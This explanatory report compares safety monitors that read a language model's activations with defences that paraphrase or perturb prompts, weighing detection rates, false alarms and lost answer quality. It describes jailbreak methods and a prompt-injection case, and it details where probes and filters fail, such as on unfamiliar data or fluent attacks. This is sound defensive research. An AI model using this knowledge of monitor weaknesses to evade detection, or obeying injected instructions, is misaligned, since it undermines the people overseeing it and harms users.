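# Do safety monitors that read a model's activations cost less performance than defences that rewrite its input?

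## How each kind of defence can make a model worse

Developers train large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer such a request despite this training. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) explains that some jailbreaks wrap the harmful request in a template, for instance by placing it after a prefix tuned to make the model comply. Others rephrase the request, often using a second language model.

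In a prompt injection, the attacker instead hides instructions in material the model handles for somebody else, such as an email or a web page, and hopes the model will follow them. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that looks up a laptop in an online shop and finds a request in the product description to email the user's search history to a stranger.

*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of jailbreak defences, divides them into two broad groups: static defences, which analyse the input without changing it, and dynamic defences, which alter the input to disrupt any attack it may contain. Input transformation defences are dynamic because they paraphrase or perturb the prompt, and the model answers the changed version. Activation monitors are static. They read the numbers the model computes while processing the prompt and raise an alarm if those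 numbers look like the ones an attack produces.

Monitors can make the model's answers to some requests worse, though not to most. The usual argument for monitors is that they can't do this at all, because they change neither the prompt nor the model. The loss in performance from the exceptions can be calculated.

### One harmless request, two defences

Suppose a programmer types, "Write a Python function that kills any child process running longer than 30 seconds." The request is harmless, but a careless reader might misread "kills any child".

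An input transformation defence rewrites each prompt before the model receives it. If a programmer asks for Python code that stops subprocesses after 30 seconds, a paraphraser, usually a language model itself, might produce "Write Python code that stops subprocesses which take too long," which omits the 30-second limit. A defence that replaces characters at random, as SmoothLLM does on several copies of each prompt, might turn 30 into 80. Even if the model answers the altered prompt perfectly, the programmer gets a function that does the wrong thing. Defenders accept this risk because many jailbreaks depend on their exact wording and stop working once it changes. But the defence rewrites harmless prompts too, because it does not identify which ones are attacks.

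An activation monitor leaves the programmer's sentence unchanged. A small detector computes a score from the model's internal state. If the score is low, the programmer gets the same answer she would have got without the monitor. If the score is high, the deployer typically rejects the query or cuts off the response while the model is writing it, according to *Speculative Probing* (2026). So if the monitor wrongly flags "kills any child", the programmer doesn't get her function.

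### Activations, probes and thresholds

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. The list passes through a series of layers, each of which computes an adjustment and adds it to the list. The running total is called the residual stream, and the numbers at a given layer and token are called activations. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta that much of this research uses, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token. The layers also add information from earlier tokens to the lists of later ones, so the list at the last token of a prompt can contain information about the whole prompt.

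A linear probe turns such a list into a single score. Call the activations h₁ to h₄₀₉₆. The probe has one weight for each of them and a constant b:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₄₀₉₆h₄₀₉₆ + b

The formula 1 / (1 + e^(−score)) converts the score to a number between 0 and 1. To train the probe, a researcher runs the model on prompts with known labels, records the activations, and adjusts the probe's weights until its output is near 1 for attacks and near 0 for harmless prompts. This training does not change the model. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) call such probes a standard tool for monitoring language models in real time. They trained probes on 20 models and found that the lowest error a probe can reach falls as a power law in model size, so monitors on large models should have an advantage.

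A monitor raises an alarm when its score passes a chosen threshold. Fomin's probe reads the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B at the last token of the user's message. At a threshold of 0.5, it flagged 71.2% of jailbreaks, 66.7% of injections hidden in outside material, and 6.8% of harmless prompts. Raising the threshold to 0.9 reduced false alarms to 3.7% of harmless prompts, but it also reduced detection to 59.5% of jailbreaks and 53.1% of the hidden injections. Every monitor can be run at a range of thresholds, so a false positive rate (FPR, the share of harmless inputs that it flags) means little without the detection rate at the same threshold. Zenity Labs' *Looking Inside*, an account of the same work by Fomin's employer, calls the FPR "still quite high" for a standalone product and recommends the probe as one stage of a larger system.

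Deployers can also choose the threshold based on the false positive rate they are willing to accept. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for example, uses a threshold that flags at most 5% of a set of harmless validation prompts. The false positive rate on other traffic may be quite different.

### Three costs

An input transformation typically harms performance by making the model's answers less accurate or less relevant. The model still answers the request, so the user may never notice.

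A monitor typically makes a model worse by blocking harmless requests. Rewriting the input can also make the model refuse them, when the rewritten prompt appears more harmful than the original. The user can at least see that a request was blocked and rephrase it.

The time and computation that either kind of defence adds depend on how it works. A paraphraser has to finish before the model can start, and a defence that perturbs several copies of a prompt needs several answers from the model. A linear probe on a model that is already running adds only 4,096 multiplications, while the model does billions for every token it processes. But a probe needs access to the model's internals. A company that rents a closed model over the internet doesn't have that access, so it has to run a second, open model and probe that instead. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes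 such an arrangement, in which Llama-3.1-8B, an extra model with eight billion parameters, screens messages to the Japanese company's AI agents for personal data. Goodfire, which sells this kind of interpretability work, says the arrangement costs between a tenth and a five-hundredth as much as asking a large language model to judge each message with comparable accuracy.

Using a single measure of harm to users can bias the comparison towards either kind of defence. Wang and colleagues record extra delay and GPU memory, but their only measure of utility is the false positive rate (FPR). The FPR suits a defence that either blocks a request or leaves it unchanged, but it misses most of the harm a paraphraser does. The programmer whose 30-second limit was lost in paraphrasing still got an answer, so she counts as well served. Grading only the answers that a monitor lets through creates the opposite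 bias, because the monitor doesn't change those answers and the measured loss is always zero.

### The loss formulas and the break-even rate

Let M(x) be the model's answer to a harmless input x, and let u be the score of that answer, say 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. A transformation T replaces x with T(x). Its cost is the average drop in score over harmless inputs:

L(T) = E[u(M(x)) − u(M(T(x)))]

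where E stands for the average. The transformation touches every input, so every input can contribute to the loss. (Some contributions may be negative, if a paraphrase happens to make a muddled question clearer.)

Now take a monitor that blocks whatever it flags. On an unflagged input the user gets M(x), exactly what the undefended model would have given, and the loss is zero. On a flagged input the user gets a refusal, and loses the difference between the two scores. So

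L(monitor) = P(flag) × E[u(M(x)) − u(refusal) | flag]

where P(flag) is the FPR, since all the inputs here are harmless, and the second factor is the average score lost on the inputs that the monitor flags. This is the sound core of the claim that monitors do not degrade performance. The formula also marks the limit of the claim, because the loss is zero only if the monitor never blocks a harmless request that the model would have answered well.

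Two assumptions make the comparison simple. Let a refusal score zero, and let flags fall on harmless inputs regardless of whether the model would have answered them correctly. The average score on flagged inputs is then the same as the undefended model's average score on everything, A, and the monitor's loss is FPR × A. Setting this equal to the transformation's loss gives the break-even rate:

break-even FPR = L(T) / A

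If a transformation lowers a hypothetical model's accuracy on harmless questions from 80% to 76%, the model loses 4 points, or 5% of its correct answers (0.04 / 0.80 = 0.05). A monitor with a false positive rate (FPR) of 5% would cause the same loss, and one with an FPR of 0.5% would cause a tenth of it, or 0.4 points. If the transformation lowered accuracy by only 1 point, the monitor's FPR would have to be below 1.25% to do less damage.

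By this measure, the invented model would lose 5.4 points with Fomin's probe at the lower threshold and 3.0 at the higher, so the same monitor can be worse or better than the 4-point transformation depending on its threshold. Other monitors can do more damage. *LLMSymGuard* (Aswal and Hudelot, 2025) describes a filter built on the internal features of a small Llama model as protecting the model "without sacrificing model capabilities". The filter's best rule caught 78.8% of harmful prompts but blocked 21.6% of safe ones, a loss of about 17 points for a model with 80% accuracy. The test was small (250 prompts of each kind), but the gap between the description and the result is too wide for sampling error to explain. The filter leaves the model's capabilities intact, but users can't use them for the safe requests it blocks. The strictest alarm condition tested blocked no safe prompts, but it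 also caught no harmful ones, so a low rate of blocked safe prompts is useful only if the filter also detects harmful ones.

Either assumption may be wrong. A refusal might deserve a score above zero if the user can rephrase and try again within seconds, or below zero if a wrongful accusation drives the customer away. If the deployer only logs the alarm for later review, the user loses nothing. Flags may also not be independent of the model's errors. They could fall mostly on long or oddly phrased prompts that the model would have got wrong anyway, and then the loss is smaller than the formula predicts. If scores range from 0 to 1 and refusals score zero, a monitor with an FPR of 5% lowers the average score by at most 5 points.

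### When flags cluster

That ceiling applies to the average user, but false alarms may be spread unevenly. Suppose a tenth of the people using the invented model ask about chemistry, and all of the 5% monitor's false alarms fall on them. The monitor now blocks half of their requests, and their score drops from 80% to 40%, while everybody else's stays at 80%. The overall loss is still 4 points, the same as the transformation's, even though the model has become much less useful to the people asking about chemistry.

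Fomin's results show this kind of clustering by source of text. Five of his datasets contain only harmless text, so the probe's false positive rate (FPR) on each is one minus its accuracy. The last column below converts this rate into accuracy points lost, assuming the model itself is 80% accurate on every dataset.

| Harmless source | Prompts | FPR at threshold 0.5 | Points lost at 80% accuracy |
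|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly (general questions) | 10,000 | 0.4% | 0.3 |
| OpenOrca (instructions) | 9,997 | 2.0% | 1.6 |
| softAge (technical and other queries) | 1,001 | 4.9% | 3.9 |
| 10k prompts (mixed requests) | 9,924 | 7.6% | 6.1 |
| Enron (business emails) | 10,000 | 17.4% | 13.9 |

The overall 6.8% is the average of these rates, weighted by the number of prompts. The Enron emails make up about a quarter of the harmless prompts but more than 60% of the false alarms. This probe therefore harms performance far less than the 4-point transformation in a service that answers trivia, but far more in one that handles office email.

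Fomin obtained these figures by leaving each dataset out of the training data and then testing on it, so the probe had not been trained on any Enron emails. When he trained it on Enron emails and tested it on others from the same collection, accuracy rose to 99.2%, which means an FPR of 0.8%. That FPR is about twenty times lower, though the comparison is rough because the two test samples differ. How often a monitor flags harmless requests seems to depend largely on whether its builders had examples of the traffic it would receive.

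The damage from transformations is probably also concentrated in certain types of request. A paraphrase does little harm to a request for dinner ideas but a lot to one that depends on an exact number or a line of code. For either kind of defence, a deployer would want to know the performance loss on each type of request before trusting the average.

### What "interpretability-based" promises

Activation monitors are often called "interpretability-based" because probes came out of research that tries to explain what happens inside neural networks. The label describes where the detector gets its input, and people may still be unable to say why it fired. A linear probe has 4,096 weights, none of which has to correspond to an idea a person would recognise. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, has argued that a probe used only as a classifier should count as a baseline from outside interpretability.

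An accurate probe may be detecting something other than harm. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, trained a probe to tell AI-written text from human text and found that it responded most strongly to punctuation. In their data, the AI texts tended to end with a full stop and the human ones with a space. Attack detectors can have the same problem. The probes in *False Sense of Security* (2025) exceeded 98% accuracy on data like their training data but lost between 15 and 99 percentage points on other data. Fomin found a milder drop in AUC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). His probe's AUC fell from 0.996 on familiar datasets to 0.912 on unfamiliar ones.

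Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to supply the missing explanations. An SAE is a second, smaller network that converts an activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Fomin's SAE converts the 4,096 numbers in a Llama-3.1-8B activation vector into 131,072 features. Researchers hope that each feature stands for something a person can name, such as role-play requests or questions about explosives. A probe can take these features as input instead of the raw activations.

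Probes on SAE features usually detect less well than ordinary probes. Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE probes beat the best ordinary method on only 2.2% of 113 classification tasks. In March 2025, a Google DeepMind team, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, reported that ordinary linear probes detected harmful intent almost perfectly, even with kinds of jailbreak absent from the training data. Probes on a handful of SAE features did distinctly worse on those new jailbreaks. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations also did worse than one trained on the originals, which suggests that the SAE loses some of the relevant information. *Do SAE Features Actually Help Detect Jailbreaks?*, a single-author 2026 preprint by Rahman, reports that raw activations did better on all four models tested, by 0.949 to 0.712 on the smallest and 1.000 to 0.949 on the largest,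 on the same 0.5-to-1 scale. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) reports that raw activations also did better than SAE features at predicting how AI agents use tools.

Some results favour SAE probes. Goodfire found that they handled the move from synthetic training data to real customer messages better than raw probes did, though the task was spotting personal data, much of it in Japanese. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, by Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, and *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) also report an advantage for SAE features. Kantamneni and colleagues offer a partial explanation, pointing out that Gallifant and colleagues compared against single-token baselines. Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE probes using every token in a prompt beat ordinary probes using only the last token 19.6%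 of the time, but the figure dropped to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could also use every token. This difference can't explain every result, because Fomin gave both kinds of probe the same token and got opposite results on two models. Raw activations did better on Llama-3.1-8B (AUC of 0.912 against 0.838), and SAE features did better on Google's Gemma-3-27B (76.2% accuracy against 68.3%). Raw activations look like the better default for detection, though nobody can yet predict the exceptions.

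SAE features are more useful for cleaning a detector's training data and explaining its alarms than for the detection itself. Smith and colleagues used them to discover that their harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, including which ones ended in brackets, and cleaned up the data before training. That may be part of the reason their ordinary probes worked so well on new jailbreaks. Rahman proposes detecting with raw activations and consulting SAE features only for the prompts that the probe flags. Zenity Labs runs a similar pair, so that an analyst can see roughly why an alarm went off without reading the customer's conversation. But these explanations may be misleading. Among the 50 SAE features with the largest weights in Fomin's Llama probe, 28% lost more than half their weight, or changed sign, when he removed one dataset from the training data. An analyst who takes those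 features as the reason for an alarm may instead be learning which dataset the prompt resembles.

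## Paraphrasing and random perturbation of prompts

Researchers tried cleaning up the inputs to image classifiers before they tried it with language models. An attacker can alter a photograph's pixels slightly so that a classifier mislabels it, and defenders hoped to remove such alterations by compressing or smoothing every image first. A typical version encodes the image with a generative model and decodes it again, according to *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild et al., 2023). Compression and smoothing also remove detail from clean images, which can make the classifier less accurate on them. Rewriting prompts can likewise remove detail from harmless prompts and make a language model's answers less accurate.

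### Paraphrasing and re-tokenization

Jain and colleagues tested paraphrasing as the text equivalent. They had GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, paraphrase each prompt in at most 100 tokens, and gave the target model only the paraphrase. The attacks added a string of optimised nonsense to a harmful request, and the paraphraser usually dropped the string. The attack success rate (ASR) fell from 79% to 5% on Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, and from 96% to 33% on a similar model, Guanaco. On a third model, Alpaca, it fell only from 96% to 88%. Removing the string leaves only the model's existing safety training to block the request, and Alpaca complied with 95% of harmful requests even without an attack.

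To measure how much paraphrasing lowers performance, Jain and colleagues paraphrased harmless instructions from AlpacaEval, a benchmark on which a judge model compares each answer with one from a reference model. Scores dropped by about 10% on Vicuna and Alpaca and by 15% on Guanaco. Part of the drop occurred because GPT-3.5 occasionally answered the instruction instead of paraphrasing it, and Vicuna, given this answer as its prompt, thanked the user for the information. A better paraphraser would avoid that mistake. The 100-token limit is a more basic problem, because a user who pastes in a page of text and asks a question about it would lose most of the page. Jain and colleagues also suspected that the drop would be larger for prompts that contain worked examples.

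Using a paraphraser also means running and protecting a second model. *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025) raises this concern about most of the jailbreak defences it reviews. Jain and colleagues showed that, with access to a paraphraser's internals, they could make it reproduce an attack string intact.

Re-tokenization changes how a prompt is cut into tokens without changing its text. A tokenizer normally merges characters into the longest pieces it knows. Jain and colleagues skipped a random share of these merges, so that "studying" might reach the model as "study" and "ing". They hoped that attacks would depend on particular tokens and ordinary requests would not.

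When the tokenizer skipped 40% of its merges, Vicuna's win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 54.4% to 47.6%, and Guanaco's from 53.2% to 48.9%. These relative drops of 12% and 8% are roughly as large as those from paraphrasing, but skipping merges protected the models much less. Attacks still succeeded 52% of the time on both models, and on a third, Falcon, their success rate rose from 70% to 78%. Vicuna also complied with 11% of harmful requests that contained no attack, up from 6%. Its safety training seems to have depended partly on words being split into tokens in the usual way.

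Jain and colleagues thought paraphrasing was most realistic as a second step, applied only to prompts that a detector has flagged. One of their detectors flags text to which a language model assigns low probability, and its stricter version flagged about 9% of ordinary AlpacaEval prompts. By the loss formulas, blocking those prompts would lower the score by about 9%. Paraphrasing them instead, at a loss of 10% each, would lower it by about 1%, provided that paraphrasing lowers scores on flagged prompts no more than on others.

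### SmoothLLM: random typos and a vote

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, relied on a different weakness of nonsense strings, which often stop working when a few of their characters change. Their defence has five steps:

1. Make N copies of the prompt, usually no more than 20.
2. Change a share q of the characters in each copy at random. The "swap" version replaces characters scattered through the prompt, "insert" adds new characters, and "patch" replaces one unbroken stretch.
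3. Run the model on every copy.
4. Label each answer as jailbroken or not, and take a majority vote.
5. Return one answer, picked at random from those that agree with the majority.

If each character has a 10% chance of changing, a five-letter word stays intact about 59% of the time (0.9⁵). The programmer's request for a function that kills any child process after 30 seconds is 84 characters long, so about eight of them change. Language models cope well with typos in ordinary words because the rest of the sentence usually reveals the word, but nothing else in this request reveals the number. The "30" stays intact in 81% of copies (0.9²). Robey and colleagues drew replacements from 100 characters, only ten of them digits, so a damaged "30" usually looks damaged, and it becomes a different number in fewer than 2% of copies.

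Random changes damage code more, because a name has to match everywhere it appears. When 10% of characters are changed, a ten-letter variable name that occurs three times in a pasted program stays intact in all three places in about 4% of copies (0.9³⁰). When 5% are changed, it stays intact in about 21%. A capable model may repair the damage, but it has to infer which spelling the programmer meant.

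Voting repairs little of this, because the vote concerns only whether the answers are jailbroken. If the model refuses a few copies because they are too garbled, the other copies outvote them. But the programmer still gets the answer to one randomly chosen copy, and her "30" is intact in that copy 81% of the time, however many copies the defence makes. Tallying the content of the answers would help more, since with ten copies, a majority would contain the right number about 97% of the time. That only works where answers can be counted, as in a multiple-choice test, and not for essays.

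Robey and colleagues measured the loss in performance on three question-answering benchmarks, changing 2% or 5% of characters. On PIQA, which asks about everyday physical tasks and offers two options per question, Llama-2-7B scored 76.7% undefended. With 5% of characters swapped, it scored 55.1% with two copies and 64.3% with 20. Guessing gives 50%, so even with 20 copies the swaps removed almost half of Llama-2's advantage over guessing. Patch changes lowered its score less, to 70.3% with 20 copies. Vicuna-13B fell from 77.4% to 66.1% with swaps and 71.9% with patches.

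Robey and colleagues describe the defended and undefended scores on the other two benchmarks, OpenBookQA and ToxiGen, as "particularly close". Neither benchmark left much room for scores to fall. In ToxiGen, models judge whether a text is toxic, and both models scored between 51% and 53% undefended, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. OpenBookQA has four options, so guessing gives 25%. The undefended models scored about 33%, but with 5% of characters swapped they scored between 22.8% and 24.8%, so the defence removed all the knowledge that this test could measure.

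The defence hurt attackers who used nonsense strings more than it hurt users. With ten copies and 5% of characters changed, the success rate of these attacks on Vicuna fell from 58% to 1%. The defence worked less well against requests that a second language model had rephrased in fluent English, whose success rate fell from 82% to 47%. Some of the paper's other protection figures come from the best of several settings, with up to 20% of characters changed. Scores on a benchmark of exact instructions fell steadily as that share rose, so a deployer can't assume that one setting gives both the best protection and the smallest loss.

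Extra copies increased computation much more than waiting time. On Vicuna, each prompt took 3.7 seconds with two copies and 4.2 seconds with ten, presumably because the hardware processed the copies in parallel. A provider that serves many users at once would still have to pay for the extra computation.

### Semantic smoothing

*Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2024) keeps the copies and the vote but replaces the random typos with seven kinds of rewrite meant to preserve meaning: correcting the spelling, putting verbs in the past tense, substituting synonyms, translating, summarising, paraphrasing and reformatting. The target model does the rewriting, so each copy needs one run to rewrite the prompt and another to answer it.

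A small network chooses the rewrites for each prompt. In training, it was rewarded when the model refused an attack or answered a harmless prompt correctly. It learned to favour summarising and reformatting for attacks, and spelling corrections and changes of tense for harmless prompts, so in effect it learned to detect attacks. Much of its advantage over other rewriting defences comes from leaving harmless prompts almost unchanged.

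Ji and colleagues compared the defences on the same three models, so their figures are easier to compare than those of the earlier papers. They used AlpacaEval and a benchmark that tests whether models follow exact instructions, such as writing a film review entirely in lower case. The table gives the share of exact instructions each model followed and its win rate on AlpacaEval, both in per cent.

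| Defence | Exact instructions: Vicuna-13B | Llama-2-7B | GPT-3.5 | AlpacaEval: Vicuna-13B | Llama-2-7B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8 | 44.7 | 60.8 | 86.9 | 90.4 | 92.7 |
| Paraphrasing by a second model | 29.8 | 29.2 | 40.7 | 72.2 | 80.4 | 81.3 |
| SmoothLLM, swap | 18.7 | 14.3 | 38.3 | 58.7 | 67.9 | 77.6 |
| SmoothLLM, patch | 29.2 | 25.8 | 43.3 | 70.1 | 75.2 | 80.2 |
| Semantic smoothing, summaries only | 29.1 | 25.7 | 42.5 | 63.1 | 73.7 | 83.4 |
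| Semantic smoothing, learned choice | 44.2 | 31.1 | 58.7 | 84.4 | 81.9 | 90.3 |

Paraphrasing lowered the three models' scores by 33% to 36% on exact instructions, but by only 11% to 17% on the more general requests in AlpacaEval. In one of the paper's examples, the original prompt asked for a film review in English and in lower case, and the rewritten prompt kept only the lower-case requirement. The model would probably have written in English anyway, but if the user had asked for French, the same omission would probably have produced a review in the wrong language.

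These benchmarks don't measure code or arithmetic separately, so the argument that rewriting harms performance on those tasks relies on the mechanism and on the results for exact instructions. The models tested are also old, and newer ones may read damaged prompts better and paraphrase more faithfully, but they can't restore a requirement that the rewrite has deleted.

Using a trained network to choose the rewrites did far better on two of the models. GPT-3.5 lost 3.5% of its score on exact instructions and Vicuna lost 5.6%, though Llama-2 lost 30%. Ji and colleagues had trained the network partly on 50 other prompts from the same benchmark, which may have helped. But the training set contained nothing from AlpacaEval, and the losses there were also small (about 3% for GPT-3.5 and Vicuna, and 9% for Llama-2).

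If a blocked request scores zero, these percentages are also the break-even false positive rates for a monitor. On exact instructions, a monitor could wrongly block up to a third of harmless requests and still do no more damage than paraphrasing. To match the learned choice on GPT-3.5, it could wrongly block at most 3.5%. Fomin's probe, which flagged 3.7% or 6.8% depending on its threshold, would do far less damage than paraphrasing but more than the best form of semantic smoothing. The comparison is rough because Fomin used a different model and different prompts.

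A detector that reads text also reduced performance in this study. It left the prompt unchanged and had the model check its own answers for harmful content. Vicuna's score for following exact instructions fell to 28.7%, slightly lower than with paraphrasing. Ji and colleagues attribute the drop to false alarms.

The learned choice also protected well against attacks designed with the defence in place. In one such attack, a second model keeps rephrasing the request. The learned choice cut this attack's success rate on Vicuna from 76% to 34%, while paraphrasing cut it only to 70%. Only a detector that erases parts of the prompt and checks what remains did better, at 28%, but it lowered Vicuna's score for following exact instructions to 22.9%.

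### Returning the answer to the original prompt

All the losses so far arise because the user receives an answer to a changed prompt. A defence can instead run changed prompts only as a test and return the answer to the original prompt if the test raises no alarm.

Robey and colleagues tried a variant of SmoothLLM that still takes a vote over the perturbed copies but, depending on the result, returns the model's answer to the unperturbed prompt. On the benchmark of exact instructions, this variant matched the undefended model at every rate of perturbation, so SmoothLLM's loss in performance had come from answering the perturbed copies.

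The safety result is harder to interpret. Robey and colleagues report about the same protection as before. But as they describe the rule, the defence returns the answer to the original prompt when the perturbed copies do not produce a jailbreak. An attack that fails under perturbation meets that condition, so the user would receive the jailbroken answer. To work, the defence would have to return the original answer only when the model refused few or none of the copies. The reported attack success rates of 0% to 2% for nonsense strings suggest that the actual program did something like this, but another team should check.

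Back-translation also returns the model's answer to the original prompt, unless the model refuses. In *Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) first have the model draft an answer to the prompt as the user typed it. If the draft is a refusal, the user gets a refusal. Otherwise, a second model reads the draft and guesses what request could have produced it, choosing the most harmful possibility if there are several. The target model then answers the guessed request. If it refuses, the user gets a refusal. Otherwise, the user gets the original draft.

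The guessed request tends to be plain because the second model never receives the attacker's wording. A jailbreak may disguise a request for bomb-making instructions, but the instructions themselves make the request obvious. A bad guess can cause a harmless prompt to be refused, for example if the second model infers a sinister request from the programmer's function for killing child processes. Wang, Bai and colleagues therefore check how probable the draft would be as an answer to the guessed request, and skip the test if it is too improbable.

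An answer that gets through is the model's own first draft, so its quality can't fall. The drawbacks are wrongful refusals and two more generations, one for the guess and one for the second answer. The second answer can stop after a few words, once it is clear whether the model is refusing. Wang, Bai and colleagues report little effect on quality on MT-Bench, a set of 80 harmless prompts for which GPT-4 grades the answers from 1 to 10. With so few prompts, a wrongful refusal rate of 1% or 2% could easily go unnoticed.

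Back-translation also stopped more attacks than paraphrasing or SmoothLLM in their tests. When the attacker could adapt to the defence, attacks on Vicuna-13B succeeded 44% of the time under back-translation, 96% under paraphrasing and 98% under SmoothLLM. Without a defence, they succeeded 92% of the time. An attack counted as successful only if a GPT-4 judge gave the answer the maximum harmfulness score, so a looser standard would raise all of these rates.

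JailGuard uses changed prompts only to detect attacks. It mutates the input in several ways, collects the model's answer to each version and measures how much the answers differ. A harmless question should get roughly the same answer each time. A fragile jailbreak may succeed on one version and be refused on another, and JailGuard detects the attack from that difference. Hong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: Systematizing LLM Prompt Security*, classify this kind of comparison as detection, which flags an attack without intervening.

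JailGuard does not require the user to receive an answer to a mutated prompt. If the deployer returns the answer to the original prompt whenever JailGuard raises no alarm, those requests lose no answer quality and the loss formula for monitors applies. JailGuard can still raise false alarms, possibly on requests such as "write me a poem", where good answers differ anyway. It also needs more computation, since with eight mutated versions the model would have to run nine times, whereas a probe needs only the run that produces the answer.

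JailGuard and back-translation can therefore avoid damaging the answers, as an activation monitor can. They work from outside the model, so they also suit a company that rents access to a closed one. A probe's remaining advantage is mostly that it is faster and needs less computation.

### Attacks in ordinary language

*Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, August 2026) audits input-side defences against jailbreaks phrased in ordinary language. These jailbreaks contain no nonsense string that rewriting could damage. Their harmful intent lies in the meaning of the text, so a rewrite that preserves the meaning should also preserve the attack.

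The audit used 100 attack prompts, mostly from public sources, and six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. SmoothLLM used ten copies of each prompt with 10% of characters swapped, and semantic smoothing used seven rewrites. The audit also covered self-denoised smoothing, which hides 30% of the tokens in each of seven copies, has the model fill the gaps, and takes a vote. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, judged the answers, and three people checked a sample of its verdicts.

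| Defence | Mean ASR, six models | Phi-4 | Granite 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.33% | 24% | 56% |
| SmoothLLM | 15.17% | 38% | 49% |
| Semantic smoothing | 16.00% | 32% | 62.5% |
| Self-denoised smoothing | 10.66% | 36% | 28% |

Four of the six models refused every attack without any defence, and nearly all the successful attacks were on Microsoft's Phi-4 and IBM's Granite 4.1. If each conversation counts as an independent trial, chance could plausibly explain the difference between 13.33% and each of the three defended averages. The audit gives no good evidence that SmoothLLM or semantic smoothing makes models less safe overall, but it also found no protection from either.

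Pratap and colleagues emphasize the rise on Phi-4 under SmoothLLM more, from 24% to 38%. They suggest that typos disrupt the surface patterns that trigger a refusal but leave the request understandable. This is plausible and fits the earlier finding that re-tokenization made Vicuna comply with more harmful requests. But the statistical evidence for the rise is modest (p ≈ 0.03), and they made 30 such comparisons without correcting for multiple testing.

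Their figures can also change for reasons unrelated to a defence. A filter that only blocks prompts or passes them on unchanged can't make a model more compliant, yet the success rate on Google's Gemma 4 was 0% with no defence and 5% behind such a filter. Differences of a few points between two results therefore mean little. The drop on Granite under self-denoised smoothing, from 56% to 28%, is too large to dismiss in this way, though 43 of the 600 runs with that defence ended in errors.

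Pratap and colleagues didn't test harmless requests, so the audit doesn't show how much these defences reduce performance on current models. It does weaken the case for accepting such a loss. SmoothLLM lowered performance on PIQA in exchange for near-complete protection against nonsense strings, but it gave no measurable protection against attacks in ordinary language.

Detectors that read only the text did no better. A filter for improbable text raised no alarm in 3,000 trials, because fluent attacks look like ordinary prose. A separate test spread attacks over four turns and used a monitor that read the whole conversation after each turn, leaving every prompt unchanged. The monitor flagged 12.1% of the 2,526 successful jailbreaks, but 15.1% of the conversations without a jailbreak.

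## SALLIE: a detector presented as avoiding the loss

In April 2026, three researchers at Intuit, an American accounting and tax software company, described SALLIE, a detector that looks for jailbreaks and prompt injections in text and images (Azov, Rivlin and Shtar, 2026). In their first abstract, they objected that existing defences often degrade performance by transforming the input, and they offered SALLIE as a way to avoid this.

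A later version, from August 2026 at the latest, has a new title and makes a different objection. In its abstract, Azov and colleagues write that existing defences often cover too few kinds of threat or add computation. They still list input transformations, but now as a source of extra computation rather than worse answers. Their only objection to SmoothLLM and JailGuard is that they call the model repeatedly.

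Neither version tests the original claim. Azov and colleagues cite SmoothLLM and paraphrasing but run neither, and they never measure how well a model answers harmless requests, even in the appendices. The argument that SALLIE preserves answer quality is therefore based on its design, which changes neither the input nor the model. They did measure how often SALLIE flags harmless inputs, which determines the loss if a deployer blocks everything it flags.

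### Scoring an input by its neighbours

SALLIE stands for Single-Pass Activation Lookup for Layerwise Input Evaluation. It stores the activations of about 44,000 harmless and 20,000 malicious examples and looks up those most similar to a new input's activations. A linear probe instead condenses its training examples into a set of weights. Azov and colleagues built SALLIE for vision-language models, which convert images into the same kind of internal representation as text.

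SALLIE handles a new input in five steps:

1. The model processes the input once, without writing an answer. This is called a forward pass.
2. At each layer in a chosen range, SALLIE takes the activations at the last token.
3. It finds the k stored examples whose activations at that layer are most similar, and calculates what share of them are malicious.
4. It averages these shares over the layers.
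5. It raises an alarm if the average reaches a threshold τ.

In symbols, for an input x and a layer l:

p_l(x) = (number of malicious examples among the k nearest at layer l) / k

p̄(x) = (sum of p_l(x) over the chosen layers) / (number of chosen layers)

alarm if p̄(x) ≥ τ

Suppose k is 5 and the range covers three layers. The programmer asks for the function that kills child processes. At the first layer, three of the five nearest examples are malicious, perhaps because they also mention killing. At the second layer one is malicious, and at the third none. The shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0, so her request scores their average, 0.27. A jailbreak with four, five and four malicious neighbours scores 0.87. A threshold of 0.7 lets the programmer through and stops the jailbreak. A threshold of 0.9 would miss the jailbreak, and one of 0.25 would block the programmer.

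SALLIE's fourth setting, after k, the range of layers and the threshold, is whether to compress the activations first, from a few thousand numbers to a few hundred or fewer. Azov and colleagues chose the settings separately for text and for images. In what they call full calibration, they also chose all four separately for each model. In threshold-only calibration, they chose only the threshold for each model and kept the other three settings the same across models.

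### False alarms and missed attacks

The test set contained 1,060 harmless inputs (600 texts and 460 questions about images) and 1,559 malicious ones (913 texts and 646 images). Azov and colleagues ran SALLIE on three small open models: Google's Gemma-3, Microsoft's Phi-3.5-vision and SmolVLM2. They chose the settings on a separate validation set, looking for the lowest false negative rate (FNR, the share of attacks missed) that kept the FPR at or below 0.1%. With full calibration, the test gave these results:

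| Model | FPR, text | FPR, images | FNR, text | FNR, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
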